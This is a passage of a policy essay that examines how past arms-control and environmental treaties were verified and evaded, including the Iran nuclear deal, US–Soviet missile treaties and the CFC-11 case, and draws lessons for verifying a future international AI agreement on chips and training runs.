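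Inspectors also monitored each stage of production. Instruments measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened stored equipment. The IAEA could track uranium concentrate from the mills for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20. To run a secret plant, Iran would also have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges. If the plant, the uranium and the centrifuges each had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, the chance of all three escaping notice would have been 12.5%.

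The deal also set deadlines for disputes over undeclared sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access, a commission of the eight parties could decide the matter with five votes, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block a decision that the other five supported. The process could last no more than 24 days.

### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was within its enrichment limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year, while European governments failed to make up for the lost trade. In the summer of 2019, it began to exceed them openly, one after another. The inspectors detected the breaches promptly because Iran was not trying to hide them.

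Monitoring then weakened in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops. That April Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. By 2024 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities.

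The Iran nuclear deal began to fail because the United States, its strongest member, left, not because inspectors missed hidden enrichment. The deal was tight for Iran but loose for the United States. Iran had shipped its uranium abroad and put its centrifuges under seal, so it needed years to rebuild its position, while the United States mainly had to keep sanctions lifted and could restore them by presidential order. An AI agreement would have the same imbalance if a weaker state gave up chips or training runs in exchange for access to another country's technology, since the supplier could end that access in a day.

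The limits still had some value after the United States withdrew, because Iran's breakout time fell gradually and the other parties could watch it fall. But they had no way to make the United States return, and inspection could not stop Iran's later breaches.

### Expiry dates and gaps

Critics of the deal think it was flawed from the start, whoever left first, because Iran could move closer to a weapon just by waiting. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that even if Iran obeyed every rule, its breakout time would have fallen to about ten weeks from year 13 and below three weeks from year 16. From year eight, Iran could also have begun to build advanced centrifuges for later use, which the center's analysts call a "surge capacity".

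Critics also faulted the deal for not limiting ballistic missiles and for closing the inquiry into Iran's past weapons work before inspectors had a full account of it. Shortly before the American withdrawal, Israel revealed that its agents had taken an archive of that work from Tehran. Inspectors later found uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

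The critics were right that the Iran deal postponed the problem, and its expiry dates contributed to its collapse, since Trump cited them when he withdrew. But the dates did not make withdrawal necessary, because even on the Bipartisan Policy Center's figures, breakout time would have stayed near a year until about 2028, which left time to negotiate a successor. Iran would probably not have signed permanent limits. Negotiators on AI will find it harder to decide how long limits should last, because nobody can say which ones will still make sense in ten years. Fixed dates for renegotiation seem better than limits that expire.

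### Strikes, sanctions and lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had failed for years to explain activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States attacked three sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety and lost track of the enriched uranium.

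The 2015 negotiators had foreseen that a veto might protect Iran. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. The United States tried to use this "snapback" in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had forfeited the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in September 2025, a few weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

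Snapback is the best existing way to penalise a state that has a protector on the Council, and an AI agreement could copy it. But the sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran had agreed to inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn. When the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticising Iran on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic around the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to visit and Iran refused. The United States and Israel began new attacks on 28 February, and inspections stopped again.

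The board has been slow as well. Its rules required it to report the breach found in June 2025 to the Security Council, but it repeatedly postponed doing so to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report the breach on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely. The rules have hardly changed since 2006, when the board last reported Iran and the Council went on to impose sanctions, but the great powers no longer agree.

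In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

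Iran says that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. Western governments call this stonewalling, and Iran was withholding answers long before anyone bombed it. The fear is still reasonable for a country at war with a state that sits on the board. Helping an enemy choose targets is the most severe security risk of inspection. If states threatened to bomb data centres used to break an AI agreement, every honest declaration would also give them a list of targets.

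### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that the IAEA could be a model for an international AI body. The comparison works best for chips. Inspectors could count them, seal idle ones and track them from the factory, much as inspectors tracked uranium and centrifuge parts under the 2015 Iran deal. A rule like modified Code 3.1 would require states to declare a large data centre when they decide to build it, possibly years before the chips arrive.

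Baker is fairly optimistic about such a system if researchers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear plants are, and Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The strongest nuclear systems also grew from weaker ones. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors and later extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities. This suggests that states should start a modest AI inspectorate early, even if it has obvious gaps, so they can expand it when they are more worried.

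The comparison is much weaker for models and algorithms. The IAEA's accounting works because removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less in it. If an employee copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the original file stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A count of chips would still limit how many copies a state could run at once, but it would not show that a copy had been taken.

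Nuclear know-how has spread widely, but the safeguards survived because a state that knows how to build a bomb still needs the material. The significant quantity of highly enriched uranium has stayed at 25 kg for decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If negotiators set chip limits so that a forbidden training run would take a cheat 12 months, and algorithms then became three times more efficient each year, the same run would take four months after one year and about six weeks after two. An AI agency would therefore need the authority to tighten its limits regularly without a new treaty each time.

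Nuclear evidence also lasts longer than evidence of AI training. Inspectors could tell the age of North Korea's plutonium by analyzing it, and in Iran they found traces of work that may have ended more than fifteen years earlier. A developer can erase the records of a training run in minutes, so a 24-day dispute over access would give a cheat plenty of time. AI inspectors would need devices that record the work as it happens and keep those records out of the host's control.

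The IAEA has also never had to restrain the most powerful states. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open to it, and it has no authority over their weapons programmes. In AI, the main countries to inspect would be the United States and China. The US–Russian missile treaties are a better precedent for that case, because two rivals accepted limits on their own most important weapons and verified compliance themselves.

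## Arms limits between rival powers: warships and nuclear missiles

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships by treaty, and fifty years later the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear missiles. These were the strongest states of their day, and no authority above them could punish a breach. Inspections under their treaties ranged from none in 1922 to 18 a year under New START, which expired in February 2026. Members cheated on several of these treaties, but cheating was the main cause of the collapse of at most one.

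### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a 5:5:3 ratio for the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan, allowing the first two 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also banned new naval bases on most islands in the western Pacific, which made the ratio acceptable to Japan because an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean to attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables during the conference, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage while its delegates were still asking for 70%.

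Nobody inspected the ships. Each government reported its ships' displacement to the others, which took its word or relied on their naval attachés. Foreigners could easily count battleships, which took years to build, but they could not weigh them. Several navies exploited this. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers by well over 1,000 tons, and Japan understated the displacement of its Mogami class by at least as much. The British discovered the Italian excess by accident in 1936, when one of the cruisers needed repairs at Gibraltar, and did not protest. An extra 10 or 15% allowed thicker armour but did not change the balance between fleets.

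The treaty ended because Japan no longer wanted it. In 1922 the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a building race against the American economy. By the early 1930s, Japan had seized Manchuria, and officers who saw the ratio as a humiliation dominated its navy. Japan had also built close to its limits, while the United States was still well below its own. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, which under the treaty's terms ended the limits for everyone at the end of 1936. Japan's aims had changed much more than its underlying strength, and the United States heavily outbuilt it once the race resumed.

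The notice period gave the others time to prepare. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit but added an escalator clause, which let members build larger ships, after consulting each other, if a state outside the treaty did. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was exceeding the limit. Japan refused to answer, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

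They had sensibly responded without waiting for proof, but they had guessed too low. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens at the Kure naval yard, and American intelligence underestimated its size for most of the war. A similar clause could help an AI agreement, because members could raise a compute limit together instead of either obeying it while an outsider pulled ahead or abandoning the agreement. They would need spare chips and power already in place, because a training run can finish within months. A battleship took about four years to build, so a navy that started a few months late was not far behind.

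### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1963 stalled over whether inspectors should make three visits a year or seven. The United States had earlier asked for about twenty, so the gap had already narrowed much. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed American negotiators had told him three would be enough, and he felt cheated when Washington held out for more. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. As Daley points out, no technical expert had produced either one. President John F. Kennedy also had to get any treaty through a sceptical Senate, while Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies.

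The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where aircraft, satellites and other sensors could detect an explosion without entering the other side's territory. It remains in force and has largely ended the fallout that had alarmed people around the world. But it has lasted partly because it required the superpowers to give up so little. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) notes that it did little to slow the growth of nuclear arsenals. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests after signing, nearly all underground.

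Negotiators on AI could make the same choice. A deal that covered only giant data centres, which satellites can find, would be relatively easy to reach and keep. But it would leave out the smaller sites where a covert project would probably be.

### Counting launchers from orbit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, tightly restricted defences against missiles, because either side might feel freer to strike first if it could block retaliation.

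Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The parties relied on "national technical means", which meant their own intelligence tools. The phrase was deliberately vague because the United States had not yet publicly admitted having spy satellites. Satellites photographed silos and submarines, while ships, aircraft and ground stations tracked missile tests and recorded the data that missiles radioed back to their engineers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to hide its weapons deliberately. Both sides gave up little by making these promises, which made the satellites much more useful.

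Satellite photographs showed how many silos each country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, adding thousands without breaking the agreement. A limit on compute has the same weakness, because developers with better algorithms can build more capable AI without exceeding it.

A second agreement, SALT II, followed in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved it. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them, citing Soviet violations. This informal restraint lasted about seven years between hostile governments that could each see most of what the other was doing.

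The best-known violation of the period was of the ABM Treaty. A large radar that warns of incoming missiles can also guide interceptors to them, so the treaty allowed new ones only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it would track objects in space.

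The United States declared the radar a violation and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic missiles until it was gone. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the existing treaty, and the government agreed to tear it down. This is about as good an outcome as can be expected from a treaty without inspectors. The radar was enormous, took years to build, and would have been of little military use without a nationwide network of interceptors, which would also have taken years to build. American officials could therefore argue about it for six years at little risk. A cluster of AI chips in an ordinary warehouse would not be easy to detect, and governments could not safely argue about it for so long.

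The ABM Treaty lasted more than a decade after the violation. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew six months later, because it wanted to build defences against states such as North Korea. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could do little but object.

### What counts as adequate

"Adequate" was the American word, in the SALT years, for verification that catches significant cheating in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective" and wanted a stricter standard, but its adviser Paul Nitze defined that term in much the same way. The standard can be written as a condition:

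*time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation gives a decisive advantage*

Small violations can meet this condition even if nobody ever finds them, because they never give a decisive advantage. The Krasnoyarsk radar met it easily, although it had been under construction for about four years before anyone noticed. For AI, suppose a forbidden training run takes three months and gives a decisive advantage as soon as it ends. If inspectors need four months to find it, verification is inadequate however quickly the other states can act. If inspectors need one month, the other states have two months to stop it.

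Each term in the condition requires judgement as well as measurement. Nancy Gallagher, in a history of nuclear verification that Daley draws on, argues that governments decide politically how much risk is tolerable and sometimes exploit real technical uncertainty to get the answer they want. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles the seismic signal of an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. The method works in principle, but the state would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity unseen and keep the radioactive gases in. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that a cheating state would manage all this, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how much could go wrong and what the state would suffer if caught.

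Political motives can also lead a government to accuse a rival on weak evidence. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. Many seismologists disagreed. They pointed out that the rock under the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The results supported the seismologists and settled a dispute that had lasted more than a decade. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

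Gallagher's argument seems right if not taken too far. Instruments have detection limits that no political decision can change, but two governments can fully agree on what an instrument detects and still disagree about whether that is enough. If inspectors could reliably find covert AI clusters only above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a government that thought smaller clusters harmless would call the system adequate, while one that expected a single algorithmic breakthrough to make them dangerous would not.

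### Inspectors at the missile plants

By the late 1980s the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to let American inspectors in. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors also visited missile bases at short notice. An American team lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and checked what left it. A Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah.

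A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a breach. But the right to inspect under the INF Treaty lasted only 13 years, ending in 2001. The negotiators assumed that once the missiles and their production lines were gone, intelligence services would notice any attempt to bring them back.

Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. The US director of national intelligence later said that Russia first fired it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. An AI developer could evade a limit in a similar way by splitting a forbidden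 project into several training runs, each below the agreed limit.

American intelligence worked this out, but the United States did not accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. It still withheld most of its evidence to protect its sources, and it did not name the missile for more than three years. Russia denied the charge throughout and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. By 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. The United States imposed sanctions on companies involved, began work on a missile of its own and left the treaty in August 2019. Continued inspections might have exposed the deployment sooner, though an inspector cannot easily tell a missile's range by looking at it in its canister.

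Of the treaties described here, only the INF Treaty plausibly ended because of cheating. Even so, the United States tolerated the violation for five years after making its accusation public. President Donald Trump mentioned another reason when he announced the decision to leave: China had never joined and had built a large arsenal of the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States. The cheating gave Washington a justification for leaving and the shift in power made leaving more attractive, but nobody can say with confidence whether either would have been enough alone.

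### New START

New START took effect in February 2011. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own no more than 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. The last limit, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains, was meant to prevent either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring into service. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notice of missile launches, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

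Up to ten of the yearly inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. A crew then exposed the missile's front end, with covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The inspectors could check the declared number while learning very little else, and AI inspectors would need to do the same with training records.

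Inspectors who check ten randomly chosen missiles a year, out of several hundred, can detect large-scale cheating. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, they would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year, and a 96% chance within three years. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10% a year, but so few extra warheads would matter very little. Sampling works less well for AI, because a single hidden cluster might matter.

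Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its part in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Putin later said Russia would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

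Everyone could see this violation, but the United States had no strong answer to it. It stopped sending Russia its own data, but this did not restore inspections. American intelligence continued to monitor Russia from a distance. The State Department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. Straight Arrow News cites American officials who say that both countries stayed within the limits throughout, so the overrun, if it happened, was small enough for some accounts to leave out. An excess of 20 warheads, for example, would be 1.3% of the limit. By the standard of adequate verification, national technical means were still sufficient, at least for violations of that size.

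New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. After that they needed a new agreement, but they never seriously negotiated one. The Russian government no longer wanted to discuss nuclear weapons separately from its other disputes with the United States. A growing number of officials in Washington objected to a treaty that left out China. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China now has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. But the United States has to deter both countries, so limits it accepted when only Russia mattered now look less attractive.

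American officials also objected to Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit. The under secretary of state for arms control called this lead an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. None of these objections depended on Russia having exceeded the treaty's limits. New START ended because aims and relative power had changed, while its limits were still holding.

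### Since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal reply before the treaty ran out on 5 February 2026. Liang adds that negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. A Russian spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

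The United States and Russia could both add warheads fairly quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could load bombers with up to 800 weapons from storage, beginning within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and eventually double the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

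Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have started a large build-up. In July Gennady Gatilov, a Russian diplomat in Geneva, complained that the United States was ready to bring stored warheads back into service but acknowledged that it had not announced an increase (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, a Russian state media report). In October Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) still urged the Trump administration to add warheads, which suggests that it had not yet added many. SIPRI expects deployments on both sides to rise in the coming years.

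A habit of restraint has held, backed by a conditional Russian promise and the time it takes to load warheads. Inspections, data exchanges and the commission in which the two sides settled disputes have ended. NTI, an American security organisation, warns that without them, planners on each side will assume the worst about the other. Informal restraint can last for years, as it did with the unratified SALT II limits, but both governments had negotiated those limits in detail and broadly wanted to keep them. In 2026 only Russia has publicly committed itself, and Putin's original offer covers only the year to February 2027.

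Diplomacy has not filled the gap. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In it, they repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought, which their countries had affirmed in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The most promising detail may be that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Putin said that the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov,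 saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found in December that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China.

The two countries have so far survived without a treaty because each can already destroy the other. A few hundred extra warheads would not change that, so neither has much reason to panic if the other starts to add them. Rivals in AI may not have this security if they believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

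The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases in the near future. It describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which states would help each other's satellites count missile launchers and bombers. This would restore some confidence without inspectors on site, but, as under SALT, satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

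## The ozone treaty and the hidden production of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a loose agreement because each government reports its own production and no foreign inspectors check the factories. Its members have still phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. In the 2010s, factories in China secretly made large quantities of CFC-11, a banned gas. Scientists abroad detected the rise in emissions by measuring the air, and a year after they published their findings, emissions were back to their earlier level.

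### Limits, trade bans and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The ozone treaty limits how much of these gases a country may produce and consume, but not how much may escape into the air. Members first froze production and consumption at 1986 levels. Later amendments ended production in developed countries by January 1996 and in developing countries by January 2010 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*).

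A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken over the market. Members therefore stopped buying the gases from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans only by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. The treaty could take effect only after states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders lost access to most of the market from the start, and each new member made staying out more expensive.

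Poorer countries had used few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. Every country has now joined the treaty, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). It helped that chemical companies could sell substitutes, because countries could then stop using CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

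An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by letting members sell advanced chips only to each other. This would put more pressure on most countries than the CFC bans did, because so few companies can make the chips. But it would work poorly against a country that makes its own chips, and if either the United States or China stayed out, other outsiders might be able to buy from it. A trade ban on outsiders also doesn't prevent violations within member countries. Chinese factories broke the ozone treaty's rules after China had joined in 1991.

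### A slower decline after 2012

CFC-11 was mainly used to blow foam. Much of it stays trapped in the foam and leaks out over decades, so emissions continue long after production stops. Scientists call this trapped stock the "bank". They expected the amount of CFC-11 in the air to fall faster and faster as the bank ran down.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found the opposite. The concentration had fallen by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by mid-2017 it was falling by only about 1.0. Emissions follow from a simple sum:

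*emissions = amount that breaks down in the air + change in the amount that remains*

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 94,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total fell by only 24,000 tonnes a year, about 70,000 tonnes must have escaped into the air each year. The paper's model put emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, up by 13,000 (give or take 5,000) from the previous decade. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

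Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, and Montzka and colleagues thought they might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in industrial gases from eastern Asia also carried extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013.

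Somebody was probably making new CFC-11, because the old foam was an unlikely source of the emissions. The foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, and the demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, where measurements showed no such rise.

### From the air to the factories

The measurements at Mauna Loa pointed to a region but could not identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, looked for the companies using the gas. It contacted 25 foam companies and their suppliers, Global Insulation reported, and 18 of them, in ten Chinese provinces, were using CFC-11. The agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*, published in July 2018, less than two months after the atmospheric findings, reports that they used the banned gas because it was cheaper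 and made better foam. Traders may have exaggerated when they claimed that most of the industry used it, but they had little reason to admit falsely to taking part in a crime.

The Chinese government responded quickly. In August the environment ministry announced inspections of all companies involved in foam production (Euronews, 2018). Officials investigated 1,172 businesses, closed two illegal CFC-11 plants and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, according to Cooling Post's *China promises crack down on illegal ODS*. The ministry also disclosed that it had already dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production since 2010.

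Scientists narrowed down the source using stations at Gosan, on Jeju in South Korea, and on Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air arrived, they measured the extra CFC-11 in it and used weather records to calculate where it had come from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced the increase mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Chipperfield and colleagues put the uncertainty at 4,000 tonnes either way.

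The ministry disputed these findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The other members did not force China to confess, and their formal decision in November 2018 asked for more research without naming it. This was probably wise, since they needed Chinese officials to close the plants and a public fight over blame could have delayed that.

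NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two global measurement networks, published these estimates of CFC-11 emissions, in tonnes a year:

| | Worldwide | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The error ranges of the three global estimates overlap, but much of the uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 survives in the air. An error there would shift all three estimates together, so the changes between them are more certain than the levels. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, calculated a fall of 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in one year. The fall came before the pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump does not explain it.

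The rise in CFC-11 emissions first showed in the atmosphere in 2013, became public in 2018 and was over by 2019. The cheating therefore went on for about five years before outsiders reported it, and it largely stopped roughly a year later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because unusual winds could have explained a year or two of slower decline in CFC-11 levels.

Publicity may not be the only reason the hidden production ended. In eastern China, emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, fell suddenly in about 2016, and emissions of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, fell in about 2017, so some producers may have stopped before the production became public. Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, is the most likely cause of the global decline in CFC-11 emissions, and the timing broadly supports this.

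### What the inspections and stations missed

The 29.9 tonnes that Chinese officials seized was less than half of one percent of the yearly rise in emissions from eastern China. The factories must have made far more CFC-11 than escaped, since most of the gas stays in the foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production worldwide at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The inspections therefore found only a small fraction of the production, but atmospheric measurements still showed that most of it had ended. Other governments would have had much less reason to believe this from the ministry's word and the seizures alone.

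Self-reporting had missed all of this because the firms hid their production, and governments can report only what they know and choose to admit. The networks that detected it, NOAA's and one run mainly by universities, do not depend on members' production reports. The treaty's scientific panel had used their data for decades, so members already trusted the instruments and had a place to discuss the results.

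The same networks could not locate all the emissions. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the global rise, give or take 40 percentage points, so its share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of it. NOAA says nobody has identified the source of the rest because of gaps in the station network. None of the 20 global ground stations that Chipperfield and colleagues list is in Africa, South America or India. To trace a plume, scientists need a station a fairly short distance downwind, and two happened to be that close downwind of eastern China.

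These gaps remain. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them or on new measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that existing coverage is getting worse, and cites a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. When a treaty succeeds, its members can easily come to think they no longer need to pay for monitoring.

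HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant, is also more abundant in the air than countries' reports imply, and this discrepancy is now on the agenda. The Ozone Secretariat says that members in Kigali asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. This response is weaker than the one to CFC-11, perhaps because no one has publicly tied the discrepancy to particular factories, as the campaigners did in 2018. There is better news about CFC-12, an older gas. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence that China's phase-out has worked.

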